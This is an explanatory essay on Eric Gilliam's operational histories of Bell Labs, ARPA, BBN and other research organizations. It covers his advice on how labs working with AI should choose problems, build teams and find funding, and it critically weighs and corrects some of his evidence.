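# Eric Gilliam on designing institutions for AI-driven science

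## Who is Eric Gilliam, and what does Gilliam say about AI and science?

Eric Gilliam is an American writer who studies how the great research organizations of the twentieth century worked. In the newsletter FreakTakes, he reconstructs who picked the problems at places such as Bell Labs, who controlled the money and how the teams were organized. He writes for people about to found a laboratory or pay for one. Some of them now work in AI, and since about 2023 Gilliam has written a handful of pieces for or about them, a small part of his output. Most of his recommendations concern research in general, and readers often have to work out for themselves how to apply them to AI.

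Gilliam came to the subject as an amateur. He had worked at the University of Chicago in economist Steve Levitt's incubator for social projects. His most successful project there, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Eric Gilliam*, was a nonprofit that works to increase kidney donations. In January 2022 he set out to write five pieces and see whether anyone found them useful. Stuart Buck, who heads the Good Science Project, a think tank on science funding, hired him as a part-time fellow that April and full-time later in the year. In January 2025 Gilliam announced in FreakTakes that he was joining Renaissance Philanthropy, which sets up and runs funds for science donors, to put the history into practice. He kept the fellowship and told subscribers to expect about a third as many long histories.

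His main task in the new job is to create more of what he calls BBN-model organizations, which are research groups that pursue an ambitious technical goal by taking contracts and applied grants from customers whose needs fit that goal. A year later, in FreakTakes' *The BBN Fund* (2026), he and a cofounder, Janelle Tam, set out to raise $10 million for this work. Gilliam therefore raises money for one of the models that his histories recommend, which could bias his reports on how well it is doing.

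### Bell Labs, ARPA and the Rad Lab

Bell Labs often comes up in discussions of how to run research. AT&T, which held a near-monopoly on American telephones, set it up in 1925, and the company's steady income let scientists there work for years on hard problems. They invented the transistor in 1947, and a year later Claude Shannon, a mathematician on the staff, published the founding paper of information theory. Gilliam describes the lab's approach as "long leash, narrow fence", a phrase the journalist David Epstein took up in his book *Inside the Box*. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *For every person who needs more freedom* (2026), Epstein explains that newcomers had great latitude in choosing their work, but that Bell Labs expected them to talk to engineers and factories and find problems that needed solving.

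The US Department of Defense founded ARPA, now called DARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Each of the agency's program managers designs a research program, picks outside teams to do the work and steers them. The agency's most famous project is the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. Gilliam is interested in the contractor, a Massachusetts firm named Bolt, Beranek & Newman, which built the network's first four nodes and gave the BBN model its name.

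MIT's Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, lasted only from 1940 to 1945. The federal government paid for it, and physicists left universities across the country to join. Their one job was to turn a new British device for generating microwaves into working radar. The laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people at its peak and designed roughly half of the radar used in the Second World War.

Although a monopoly's laboratory, a funding agency and a wartime crash program are very different organizations, each had someone who knew what the research was for and could commit money to a direction for years, or at least until the war ended. Few academic scientists now work under those conditions.

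### How Gilliam works

Gilliam used to call his pieces "administrative histories" and now calls them "operational histories". He explained in FreakTakes that the earlier name drew the fewest confused stares and eye rolls from the scientists and engineers he hoped to attract. Each piece starts from a question a manager might ask, such as how Bell Labs chose its research questions, or why Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation from 1932, dared to move 80% of the budget into a field that did not yet have a name.

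Gilliam reads memoirs, oral histories and budgets, and for the ARPA pieces he also talks to former program managers. He then draws a rule from the record. For the piece on Weaver, he compares the Rockefeller budgets before and after Weaver's arrival to see how much the funding shifted, and draws the rule of specializing completely in a very young field. He chooses details that the head of a research organization could use. The pieces are long, and the one on Weaver runs to 14,000 words.

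Gilliam knows the period from about 1880 to 1965 best, and he explained why he focuses on it in an early account of FreakTakes and its aims. Economists who study innovation mostly have data from around 1970 onward, when American science had already grown richer and more bureaucratic. A founder who wants to build something small, odd and decentralized will find more examples in the earlier period. Gilliam would still use the economists' work heavily, while keeping its limits in mind.

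In *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), Gilliam argues that a donor with a new fortune should look to the past rather than reason out the ideal laboratory from scratch. Gilliam considers turning money into impact closer to a problem of "organized complexity" than to a simple one, and holds that data from real cases beat "first principles" in such problems. The term comes from Weaver's 1948 article "Science and Complexity", which distinguished three kinds of problem. Some have two or three variables, and classical physicists solved many of these with equations. Others have millions of particles moving at random, and statistics gives reliable averages for them. Problems of organized complexity fall in between. They involve a fair number of parts that all affect one another, as in a living organism or an economy, and neither method works well on them.

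In a laboratory, pay, team size, the founder's taste and the customer's patience all seem to interact, so a principle that sounds right on its own may fail in combination with the rest. This is a good argument against blueprints but a weaker one for case studies, because the same interactions make it hard for a historian to tell which feature of Bell Labs produced the transistor.

### The labs that failed

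A standard objection to learning from famous laboratories is that others may have followed the same rules and failed, and nobody studies those. Suppose that 100 laboratories open, 80 of them give their researchers freedom, and one in ten succeeds regardless of its rules. Eight of the ten successes will have given researchers freedom. A historian who studies only those ten will conclude that freedom works, although the 20 strict laboratories succeeded at the same rate. To find the mistake, the historian would need to study the 72 free laboratories that failed, which is difficult because failed laboratories seldom leave memoirs.

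The problem is worse for advice to take big risks. A funder who puts nearly everything into one field will usually end up far ahead of a cautious colleague or far behind. The most celebrated funders would therefore include many who made big bets, even if such bets did no better on average than cautious ones. Weaver's 80% can be read this way.

Gilliam does not seem to have answered the objection at length. His closest reply is an aside in *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact*, where he imagines a reader who suspects that Weaver got lucky twice, first with molecular biology and then with the crop research that led to the Green Revolution. Gilliam replies that Weaver also spotted computing. Weaver co-authored the book version of Shannon's theory of information, and Gilliam also connects him with the grant for the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI. A third success makes luck a poorer explanation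 of Weaver's record, but it is much weaker evidence of how other people would do if they copied the rule, since Weaver's judgment may have mattered more than the concentration did.

When Gilliam announced his ARPA series in FreakTakes, he promised to cover projects that people remember "more for their lessons learned than scientific outputs" alongside the successes, though in a positive tone throughout. Comparing failures and successes within one agency is useful because much else stays the same. *The BBN Fund* includes one such comparison. Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving vehicle teams made breakthroughs that DARPA's previous main contractor had missed despite having ten times the budget. A comparison of two contractors can't establish much, but it is the right kind of evidence, and there is too little of it.

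The missing cases can also be hard to interpret once someone finds them, because a laboratory can do good work inside a failing firm. In an online discussion, *Why Bell Labs Worked*, one commenter said that the electronics company RCA had tried to duplicate Bell Labs and that this arguably bankrupted it. Another replied that RCA's laboratory had produced color television and much else, and that the big mistakes came in the 1970s, when the company was buying businesses such as a car-rental chain and a frozen-dinner brand. Forum comments are poor evidence about RCA, but these show how people can disagree about whether a laboratory caused its company's failure.

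In the Foresight Institute podcast *What history can teach us about doing better science*, Gilliam argued that good ways of working can vanish by accident, so the disappearance of the old models doesn't prove that they had stopped working. He sees his job as finding what was worth keeping. He blames the decline of contract research groups on changes around them, such as universities dropping contracts to pursue federal grants and government customers becoming slow to buy. This is plausible, but it makes any revival depend on whether those conditions have changed back, which he thinks they partly have. In his advice to the AI lab Answer.AI, which the Good Science Project also published, he listed his historical cases and warned that "none are a perfect analog".

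### Who pays for research now

Gilliam's view of AI builds on a criticism of how science is funded. Most academic scientists in the United States depend on grants, mainly from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Gilliam puts the two agencies' combined spending at about $50 billion a year. A professor writes a proposal, other scientists review it, and the money goes through the university to the professor's small group. Gilliam argues that this system works badly for any project that needs a lot of engineering or draws on several disciplines.

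Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies. Most of these companies disappoint, so the investors need a few to grow enormously, and they need that growth soon because a fund lasts about ten years. On FreakTakes, Gilliam describes two gaps in what venture capital funds. One is useful work in markets that will never be worth a billion dollars. The other is work that could pay off hugely, but too late for the fund. He thinks the ARPAnet and self-driving vehicles probably both fell into the second gap.

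Focused research organizations, or FROs, are nonprofit teams that donors or governments pay up front, usually $10 million to $100 million, to solve one defined technical problem in a limited time, such as finding a cheap way to map mammalian brains. They are a recent attempt to support work that neither grants nor venture capital supports well. The nonprofit Convergent Research helps launch them. Gilliam likes the model but points out that its bottleneck is funding, since few would-be founders manage to raise the money.

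### What better ideas from AI leave unchanged

Gilliam's central claim about AI and science is that better ideas don't change how institutions decide what to fund and build. If an AI model proposes a better next experiment in biology, somebody still has to pay for it and somebody has to build the apparatus. In *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact*, he writes that better proposals alter neither how the NIH is organized nor what venture capitalists are rewarded for. Grant reviewers may still favor consensus work in existing fields, and investors may still want profits within ten years.

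He says this system neglects three kinds of work. The first is creating new fields. The second is developing instruments. He warns that without more spending on biological tools, the world may get a "super-human intelligence that is wildly under-sensed", able to reason about cells but with too few measurements to use. The third is discovery that consists mostly of doing things. For example, farm scientists have test fields for crops, but universities rarely run anything similar for construction.

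Gilliam bases the claim on incentives. He makes it in a few sentences and gives no data on how funders have treated ideas that came from AI. The argument is most convincing where ideas are easy to produce and tests are expensive, as with a new microscope or a field trial. It is much weaker in mathematics, where the idea is nearly the whole product, or in a company that owns both the model and the laboratory. It also describes funders as they are today, and Gilliam does not discuss whether a large number of good proposals might push the NIH to change. He looks instead to new donors, particularly the OpenAI Foundation.

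He has dealt with AI directly in only a few texts:

- **Between April 2023 and January 2024:** one of the two guest essays by Hammond and Gilliam in the newsletter ChinaTalk, in which Gilliam reasons from innovation in jiu-jitsu that OpenAI was the firm likeliest to keep leading.
- **January 26, 2024:** *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, his advice to Answer.AI, written at the request of its cofounder Jeremy Howard.
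- **January 16, 2026:** *The BBN Fund*, mainly about contract research, with AI labs among the new customers.
- **May 22, 2026:** *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact*, which grew out of his entry in a blog contest run by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and urges the OpenAI Foundation to learn from Weaver.

His histories of Carnegie Mellon's vehicles and of ARPA's computing projects also touch on AI, but as something ARPA funded rather than as a tool for scientists. In the May 2026 essay, he promised two more pieces. One, due in early June, was to explain how to found new organizations that give money away. The other was to explain why, in the 1940s, Weaver believed the computer would become one of the most important instruments in biology. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

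## How should a lab that works with AI choose problems and build teams?

Gilliam wrote his fullest advice to an AI lab in January 2024, for Answer.AI, a company Jeremy Howard and Eric Ries had announced a month earlier. Howard had been president and chief scientist of Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and Ries had started the "lean startup" movement in business. They had raised $10 million, very little next to OpenAI or Anthropic, and wanted to find practical uses for existing models rather than build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people. One of their questions was how best to fine-tune small models, which means training them a little further for a particular job.

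Howard planned to keep the staff "ruthlessly small" and hire generalists. He thought large teams of specialists create friction, and that one good generalist with AI tools could now work in unfamiliar programming languages. He had already grown the email service Fastmail to a million accounts with three full-time employees. The founders kept enough voting shares that investors couldn't veto their decisions, and they felt no pressure to hit revenue targets in the first year or two. Gilliam approves of nearly all of this in *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*. Howard wanted an honest assessment, but the essay is probably friendlier than an independent review would have been.

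### Lessons from Edison and General Electric

Howard compared AI to electricity between Michael Faraday's experiments in the 1830s and Thomas Edison's lighting system around 1880, when scientists had discovered a good deal but few people had turned it into anything useful. Gilliam did not find the comparison "crazy", though he thought AI was so far nowhere near as big a breakthrough as electricity. The comparison affects his advice because he thinks a lab should work differently in a young field than in a maturing one.

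Gilliam advises labs to give a team one whole system, test every part of it instead of trusting the literature, and think about manufacturing from the start. He draws this advice from Edison's laboratory in Menlo Park, New Jersey. Edison worked in a young field, and his light bulb was one part of a system that also needed a generator, wiring, underground cables and a power station. His staff built a one-third-scale model of the first Manhattan lighting district in the yard. Two weeks of rain ruined the first buried lines, so they tested coatings until a blend of asphalt, linseed oil, paraffin and beeswax kept out water and rats. Edison treated profit as a constraint. His inventions had to make money, but someone who wanted the most money for the least risk would never have chosen electric light. Where a system already existed, as with the telephone, Edison built one better part that fit directly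 into it.

The General Electric (GE) Research Laboratory came later and improved lighting that people already used. Its director, Willis Whitney, recruited William Coolidge, a scientist with some of a blacksmith's skills, who found a way to draw brittle tungsten into fine wire for filaments. Within five years, 85% of lamps used tungsten.

Whitney also employed Irving Langmuir, who cared little about light bulbs. On Langmuir's first day, Whitney told him to walk around the applied side of the lab and ask people about their projects. He could study any phenomenon that related to one of their problems. Langmuir picked the blackening of bulbs, which most people blamed on an imperfect vacuum, and spent three years on it. He found that tungsten was evaporating from the hot filament onto the glass. Adding nitrogen to the bulb slowed the evaporation a hundredfold but wasted energy, so he made the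 filament thicker and coiled it. The new bulb outlasted every other on the market, and the research that grew out of it won Langmuir a Nobel Prize.

Gilliam sees the same "long leash, narrow fence" at GE as at Bell Labs. Whitney could justify giving Langmuir three years to find an answer because colleagues were already waiting for it. Gilliam expected Answer.AI to have plenty of researchers like Coolidge, and suggested it use GE's method for any it hired who were more like Langmuir.

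He also warned the founders about several pitfalls:

- **Depending on one person.** Menlo Park worked on whatever held Edison's attention, and would probably have stopped without him.
- **Taking money from funders with different goals.** Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel computers, took money from both DARPA and private investors. Its engineers wanted to build a machine for science, while the profits were in bank databases and logistics for Walmart. It also signed a "comically expensive" lease, and went bankrupt.
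- **Measuring the wrong thing.** A lab may go a long time without a major result, and fear of wasting money can push it toward revenue or citation counts as a substitute.
- **Running other people's races.** Gilliam saw no need to compete with universities or large companies on problems they already had reasons to pursue.

The warning about funders applies to Answer.AI more than Gilliam acknowledges, because it also took venture capital. He was reassured because the founders had voting control and Howard said the investors knew they were backing a lab. Voting control prevents investors from changing the plan, but they can still decline to fund a second round.

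Answer.AI's early releases fit its plan. In March 2024 it published software for training a 70-billion-parameter language model on two gaming graphics cards. That December, with the French company LightOn, it released ModernBERT, a small model for tasks such as search and classification. Howard had promised this kind of work before Gilliam wrote his advice, so the releases don't show that the advice made a difference. Neither founder appears to have said publicly whether they followed Gilliam's most specific recommendation, to hire a systems engineer.

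### How Bell Labs found its problems

Gilliam took the idea of a systems engineer from Bell Labs. He had made the case for it in an April 2023 essay, *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, where he argues that admirers misread Bell Labs as a refuge for idle curiosity. James Fisk, one of its managers, estimated that of a thousand scientific problems, about a hundred would be interesting, and only one or two would be truly rewarding to both science and the company.

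Bell Labs' basic researchers had no boss in the usual sense, but they could not refuse a colleague who asked for help. These requests brought them problems from the rest of the company. John Pierce, who joined in 1936, recalled that his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and then left him alone. He called this "close to cruel and unusual punishment", and decided what to work on by learning who needed better tubes.

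Besides conversation, management relied on systems engineers to make such matches. These engineers made up about a tenth of the staff and came mostly from research, development and operations. They knew which parts of the telephone network wore out, what repairs cost and which technical problems were hindering service. They also followed the laboratory's research closely enough to know who might solve a problem, and they worked out many of its practical constraints before handing it over.

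Gilliam's main case is the mobile phone:

1. In January 1966, Bell Labs heard rumors that the Federal Communications Commission might release a band of radio spectrum previously set aside for television. Two systems engineers, Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter, took on the job of working out how to use it.
2. They started from a 1947 memo by two Bell engineers, Doug Ring and Rae Young. It proposed dividing the country into hexagonal cells with small antennas, so that distant cells could share a frequency without interfering.
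3. Frenkiel and Porter broke the idea into questions that engineers could answer. How large should a cell be, when every antenna was expensive? How could Bell split a cell as customers joined? How could it pass a call from one antenna to the next while the caller was driving? They climbed ladders around the country to count hills. Joel Engel, a third systems engineer, joined about a year later.
4. They estimated the costs and found that the system could pay for itself even as a specialized service for customers such as doctors and real estate agents.
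5. Development engineers took over the detailed problems. Bill Jakes led crews that drove thousands of miles to measure how terrain and obstructions affected signals, and Gerry DiPiazza's team worked on signal hardware in a stripped trailer home near Philadelphia. The systems engineers stayed on to coordinate the work.

A few people spent a year or more preparing before Bell committed hundreds of engineers. The case is better evidence for planning than for finding problems, because the basic idea was nearly twenty years old and a regulator prompted the work. Gilliam's example of finding a problem is a plastic cable sheathing that saved Bell more than its research budget for the decade. He says systems engineers exist to spot such savings, but he doesn't say that one of them spotted this one.

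Gilliam recommends at least one systems engineer for every ten or so basic researchers in an applied lab. He writes that zero is "almost surely the wrong number" and considers someone who does the job a day or two a week a half-measure. The ratio is his judgment and is not derived from data. He still held to the idea in May 2025, when he discussed the role systems engineers could play at new science organizations in an interview with the Foresight Institute. In its summary, the institute credits systems engineers at Bell Labs with identifying "billion-dollar problems".

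### How to divide the work between scientists and engineers

Gilliam would let one or two directors choose the mix of engineers and domain scientists (those trained in the subject the lab studies) to suit the problem, rather than set a fixed ratio. He takes this idea from Karl Compton, a Princeton physicist and GE contractor who became president of MIT in 1930. In a 1927 letter to the journal *Science*, Compton proposed building university departments around one or two outstanding people.

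In *How Karl Compton Believed a Research Department Should Be Run*, Gilliam (2022) illustrates the difference with a physics department that has $20 million to spend. Normally, 50 professors might each control about $400,000. Under Compton's model, two directors would control all of it. They could employ fewer professors and more technicians or data engineers, buy a large piece of equipment, or keep a single theorist to work alone and advise everyone else.

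The division of labor in Gilliam's cases is loose. At GE, Langmuir worked out why light bulbs blackened and came up with a new design, which the engineering team then took over. Gilliam also likes teams whose members understand one another's work, such as the original BBN's eight-person ARPAnet team, where the programmers knew hardware and the hardware people programmed.

Universities struggle to build such teams, partly because professors control separate budgets and partly because they advance by publishing papers that others cite. Gilliam thinks departments therefore neglect large datasets, shared software and better instruments. Pooling the money would mean taking control of it away from professors, and Compton could not do that even as president of MIT. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle group was a rare exception. Compton also had reservations about central direction, because he thought that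 basic research had to be free and that the "army-like organization" of a big industrial laboratory would not suit a university.

Gilliam's modern example is the early DeepMind, a London AI company. He estimates that before Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind had about 50 employees and perhaps up to twice the annual budget of a good university computer science department. He is wrong, however, that it spent the three years before the sale on the board game Go. DeepMind was then best known for software that learned to play Atari video games, and its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading Go player, in 2016, with Google's money and computers. So although DeepMind is a good example of a mixed team under strong directors, it is a poor example of what such a team can do on a department's budget. Gilliam asked readers to send him more cases, including failures, so that he could see when the model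 works.

The Rad Lab looks like another example, though Gilliam does not seem to have written about how it was organized. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Lee DuBridge became director and Isidor Rabi associate director, and the core staff signed up during a single physics conference in the fall of 1940. The war gave physicists a reason to leave their own research and work under someone else's direction. A peacetime lab would have to give them a different reason to do so.

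### What a new lab lacks

Bell Labs could use what its systems engineers found because its parent, AT&T, owned both the telephone network and the factories that supplied it. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, suggests this connection may be the lab's "ultimate secret". Researchers knew that a good enough idea would go into production and then into the network. By the early 1980s the lab had about 25,000 employees and a budget of $2 billion a year. It could also wait decades for an idea to be tested, which a lab with $10 million could not have done. Bell engineers conceived the cellular network in the late 1940s, and technicians only began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s.

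Gilliam concedes that Bell's size made even modest improvements valuable, and that this is not true of Answer.AI. He tells young labs not to copy Bell's ratio of about one systems engineer to each basic researcher. He also doesn't recommend the freedom that Claude Shannon had late in his time at Bell, when he juggled and rode a unicycle. Management allowed it as a reward for information theory, and Gilliam thinks Shannon achieved "little-to-nothing" with it compared with his earlier work.

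However, the systems engineer's job may depend on having a network. At Answer.AI, such a person would have no repair budget to search for expensive problems and no factory to make the solution. Gilliam's best counterexample is the original BBN, which had no industrial parent. Jordan Baruch, who worked there, identified what hospitals needed from computers and pitched a system to the NIH. So the job can exist outside a monopoly, but it then includes selling, and the lab needs a paying customer.

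Writers also disagree about why the old industrial labs declined. Gilliam blames the recession of the 1970s and the short-sighted management fashions of the 1980s, so he thinks a new organization with patient owners can bring the old methods back. *How can we enable more science fiction to become reality?*, an essay on building a private version of DARPA, argues that the decline was structural and that the conditions behind those labs are hard to recreate. If that is right, patient owners won't be enough. The easiest methods to revive should still be those that need the least from a parent company, such as sending a new researcher to ask colleagues what is going wrong.

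Quartz describes a wave of new companies modeled on Bell Labs, including Periodic Labs, which has more than $300 million, and Episteme, which is backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Judging from history, Rogers (2026) calls Episteme's aim of freeing research from bureaucracy "a tall task" in *Bell Labs 2.0?*, published in *Science*.

Episteme names both Bell Labs and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton as inspirations, but Gilliam warns against equating a Princeton mathematician's freedom with a Bell physicist's. Episteme plans to bring scientists in-house and help them develop and deploy their discoveries. By Gilliam's reasoning, it would also need someone who depends on the results.

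### When AI agents do the engineering

Gilliam gave Answer.AI this advice when AI could do much less engineering. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI had reached its goal of building an AI research intern (Constantin 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). Gilliam does not seem to have said how lab roles should change as a result, so the answers here are inferences from his cases.

AI can most easily replace the kind of people Edison hired to carry out his experiments, at least where the experiments run on a computer. This makes Howard's plan for a tiny staff look more practical than it did in 2024. But a lab with few people depends heavily on each of them, which makes Edison's weakness more likely. Coolidge's job would change less, because it involved working metal, which a person still has to do.

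Systems engineers would probably have more to do if agents let each researcher run more projects. At Gilliam's ratio of one systems engineer to ten researchers, the engineer has ten projects to vet if each researcher pursues one, and a hundred if each runs ten. Agents could take over part of the job, such as searching repair records and estimating costs. The parts that rest on trust, such as getting a factory manager to admit what keeps breaking, would be harder to hand over.

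Labs may also need people to make sense of what the agents produce. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described new AI-written manuscripts in mathematics, computer science and physics as "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand the results. Bell's systems engineers did something similar when they looked for a way to use a researcher's finding in the telephone system.

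AI agents may weaken one of Gilliam's arguments for founding new labs. A professor who couldn't afford a software engineer, or offer one a career, can now have an agent write and maintain the software. His case against university departments is stronger for instruments, which people still have to build and keep running.

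## Who should do the work, and what should program managers do?

A lab without a parent company needs someone else to pay for its work and use the results. Gilliam looks for an answer in the history of ARPA. Admirers usually credit the agency's program managers, who can back an unusual idea without waiting for a committee to agree. Gilliam thinks they mattered, but that funders who copy ARPA overlook the contractors. In an October 2024 essay, which the Good Science Project also published, he argues that the groups behind the ARPAnet, early self-driving vehicles and stealth aircraft had three traits in common:

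- They preferred projects that would push technology forward a long way.
- They built working technology for actual users, which meant managing contracts professionally and doing difficult systems engineering.
- They combined researchers and engineers more flexibly than universities do, and rewarded both.

Gilliam counts a group with all three traits as a BBN. The stealth contractor, Lockheed's Skunk Works, was part of a large defense company, so a group can apparently have them without being small or independent.

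### How a BBN compares with the alternatives

| | Money | Staff | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBN | Contracts and applied grants, won one at a time | Researchers and engineers in whatever mix the project needs | Contracts dry up or pull the group away from its goal |
| FRO | Usually $10 million to $100 million up front | A similar mix, hired faster | The founders never raise the money |
| University lab | Mostly research grants | A professor with students and postdocs, who need publications | Good ideas stop at the prototype |
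| Venture-backed startup | Investors' money, in exchange for shares | A company team working toward a product | The market is too small, or takes more than ten years to develop |

The advantage of a BBN is that more people can start one. Gilliam still recommends an FRO to anyone who can raise the money for it, because an FRO is more stable. He also accepts that many good technical goals have no customers who would pay for the steps along the way.

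His estimates of the starting cost vary. In 2024 he thought many BBNs would need a seed grant in the low millions of dollars. By January 2026, in the fundraising plan on FreakTakes, he wrote that founders could often begin with a few hundred thousand dollars. The difference affects how many BBNs a donor could expect a million dollars to create.

### The original BBN and the ARPAnet

Two MIT acoustics professors, Richard Bolt and Leo Beranek, started the firm in 1948 to work on the sound design of the United Nations headquarters. In 1957 they persuaded J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist, to give up a tenured post at MIT and lead their move into computing. Licklider wanted people to use computers interactively, at a time when most users handed in a job and waited for the results. He asked for a $30,000 machine, and when Beranek asked what he would do with it, he answered, "I don't know". Beranek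 bought it anyway. After the firm bought a second machine for $150,000, Beranek and Licklider went to Washington to find contracts to pay for it.

The most useful work came from the hospital system that Jordan Baruch pitched to the NIH. The NIH gave BBN $1 million over three years, about $10 million today, and BBN installed the system at Massachusetts General Hospital. BBN's engineers wanted to build computers that responded immediately to several people at once, and the grant paid for years of practice building them, though the engineers had no special interest in hospital administration.

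In 1968 ARPA invited bids to connect computers at different research sites. Larry Roberts, the program manager, wanted a small computer at each site to break messages into packets and pass them along telephone lines. IBM declined to bid because, according to Roberts, it thought the job would be ruinously expensive with its own machines. Five or six people at BBN worked on its proposal for three to six months, and one of them estimated that they did 90% of the design before winning the contract.

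Good Science Project's *The Third University of Cambridge* (2024), Gilliam's main account of the project, describes a small team whose members talked so often that they didn't need weekly progress meetings. Honeywell manufactured the machines. One of its computers had a fault that appeared only after several days of running, so BBN built hardware to trigger the fault more often and prove to Honeywell that it existed. The first machine went to UCLA in September 1969, and BBN had installed all four by the end of the year.

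The basic history is not in dispute, but the price needs some explanation. The $8 million Gilliam quotes is about $1 million in 1969 money, and it covers only BBN's first one-year contract. ARPA also paid the four sites to prepare their own computers, and leased the telephone lines through another contractor. By 1975 the whole project had grown to more than 50 nodes and had cost $25 million, or about $150 million today. That is still cheap for the forerunner of the internet, but the first contract was cheap only because BBN already had a team with the right experience, and the NIH had paid for much of that experience.

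It is harder to tell whether BBN was indispensable. Roberts recalled that a proposal from Raytheon, a large defense company, "competed equally with BBN". He said he chose BBN because its team was tighter and he thought it more likely to keep to the schedule. Gilliam relies mainly on interviews with the people involved and on BBN's own final report. These are good sources for how the team worked, but they can't show what Raytheon would have done.

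### Carnegie Mellon's vehicles

In the mid-1980s DARPA hired the defense company Martin Marietta to build a self-driving truck called the Autonomous Land Vehicle, with university researchers supplying software to interpret the camera images. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) reports that Martin Marietta asked for precise intermediate targets and then met them with as little new technology as it could. Many of the academics wanted interesting algorithms, which often failed on a real vehicle. DARPA dropped Martin Marietta as the main contractor after the first phase, and the project effectively continued at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU).

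CMU's Robotics Institute gave engineers and project managers careers like those of professors. Chuck Thorpe, who managed the vehicle project, recalled his boss telling him not to worry about papers or awards, because "that vehicle has to move down the road". Each graduate student's dissertation project was to improve one component, which had to fit into the whole vehicle. If a component was especially risky, Thorpe might put several students on it so that at least one would succeed. In 1988 one of the students, Dean Pomerleau, built ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer.

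Gilliam gives no source for his claim that the previous contractor, Martin Marietta, failed with ten times the budget. Elsewhere in the same plan he puts the cost of CMU's first vehicle breakthroughs at about a thousandth of the NSF's budget that year, which would be roughly $1.5 million. That makes the ratio plausible, but the two groups had different jobs. Martin Marietta had to stage public demonstrations on a schedule. In *Strategic Computing*, an independent history written with Philip Shiman, Roland (2002) titles part of the chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". "Failed" is also too simple, because the truck did drive. Lockheed Martin, the company's successor, presents it as a pioneering success that steered itself along a road after only nine months of work, though it has an obvious interest in telling the story that way.

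Gilliam's most striking number also needs correcting. He writes that in 1995 a CMU vehicle with a neural-network steering system drove across the United States 98.5% autonomously. The team logged 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, and the computer only steered while a person worked the accelerator and brake. The vehicle used RALPH, a later Pomerleau program, rather than ALVINN. RALPH estimated the curve of the road directly from the camera image, without a neural network. The drive was still remarkable for 1995, but it was not an early success for neural networks.

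The CMU work also did not quickly give the military what it wanted. By 2002, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, more than a decade of military-funded research on autonomous vehicles had produced "only a few slow and clumsy prototypes". DARPA then turned to a public competition. The CMU case is good evidence that a team can make technical progress by putting engineers and researchers under one roof, but weaker evidence that a good contractor is enough to produce something the customer can use.

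### What a program manager should do

Gilliam's model of a program manager is Roberts, who did a lot of technical work before BBN had a contract. He consulted everyone in ARPA's computing community who might be useful, and adopted computer designer Wes Clark's suggestion to put a small machine at each site instead of one large machine in the middle of the country. ARPA chose the sites and the speed of the lines. After that, Roberts left daily decisions to BBN but talked to someone on the team nearly every week, including the engineers working on individual parts. When they disagreed, they argued until they settled the matter, which could take days.

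Roberts also did things that a contractor could not do for itself. Many of the sites depended on ARPA for their computing budgets, so he could push reluctant professors to get their machines ready. A public demonstration in October 1972 gave everyone a deadline, and Gilliam reports that the academics responded much better to the deadline than they had to the existence of bugs. Roberts also accepted imperfect technology. For a year or more, users could crash the network by sending too much data, so they agreed not to while BBN worked on a fix.

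Gilliam adds that a program manager who can't find a suitable contractor should consider helping to create one. Roberts didn't need to do this because BBN already existed. When Gilliam meets program managers at ARIA, the British agency, he tells them they don't have to limit themselves to existing contractors.

How much of this a manager can do depends on the agency, and DARPA has changed a great deal. Gilliam explains the changes with three variables, one of which is the amount of oversight. In the 1960s a manager could phone a researcher, agree on a project and approve the proposal almost as soon as it arrived. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 required formal bidding for far more contracts and limited managers' contact with possible bidders. Roland and Shiman, whom Gilliam quotes, write that this made planning the vehicle project "doubly difficult", because its manager could no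 longer discuss with researchers who would do what. Another manager, Paul Losleben, said he had twice the budget and accomplished less. But ARPA had also put the ARPAnet contract out to bid, and CMU's best work came after the 1984 law, so neither of Gilliam's main cases depended on avoiding competitive bidding.

Institutions can also vary in who sets the vision. In DARPA's early computing office, the director often chose the goals, although people often assume that the agency's program managers have always chosen their own. In the early 1980s the office's director, Robert Kahn, believed that AI would need computers about a thousand times more powerful. He funded faster chips, new kinds of software and machines with many processors working in parallel, although he thought some of these were much more likely to succeed than others. Managers who each followed their own judgment might not have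 funded the unlikely ones.

The last variable is how soon the work must pay off and how directly it must serve the military. ARPA's approach to this changed over time, so anyone who wants to copy ARPA has to decide which version to copy. In the 1960s the computing office assumed that whatever was good for the country would be good for the armed forces. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, demanded clear applications and measures of progress. Kahn took over the computing office in 1979 on the condition that DARPA spend more on basic research. Under Tony Tether in the 2000s, managers often needed one of the armed services to promise to continue funding a project if it met its targets.

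### ARIA as a test of demand

Gilliam's modern evidence comes mostly from ARIA. A postdoc applying for a grant there can tick a box to accept the money as a new, independent research organization. They can then hire engineers at market wages and negotiate the contract without going through a university's administrators. ARIA's program managers can also make multimillion-dollar bets on brand-new organizations.

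Gilliam calculated in January 2026, from ARIA's figures for its most recent fiscal year, that its few BBNs together had won more funding than any British university except one. They had won more than all the labs at Cambridge combined. One of them, the engineering firm Amodo Design, matched Oxford on its own. It had won some of its first contracts while working from a founder's living room.

These figures show that one funder wanted to hire such groups, but not that the groups did better research than the universities. ARIA had been funding projects for less than two years, and Gilliam ranks recipients by money won, not by results. Amodo accounts for a large part of the total, although the other groups together still won more than Edinburgh. Gilliam warns that contract awards are lumpy and that readers should not take any one ranking too seriously, yet he declares the question of demand settled.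 That conclusion is too strong to draw from a single agency with unusually flexible rules.

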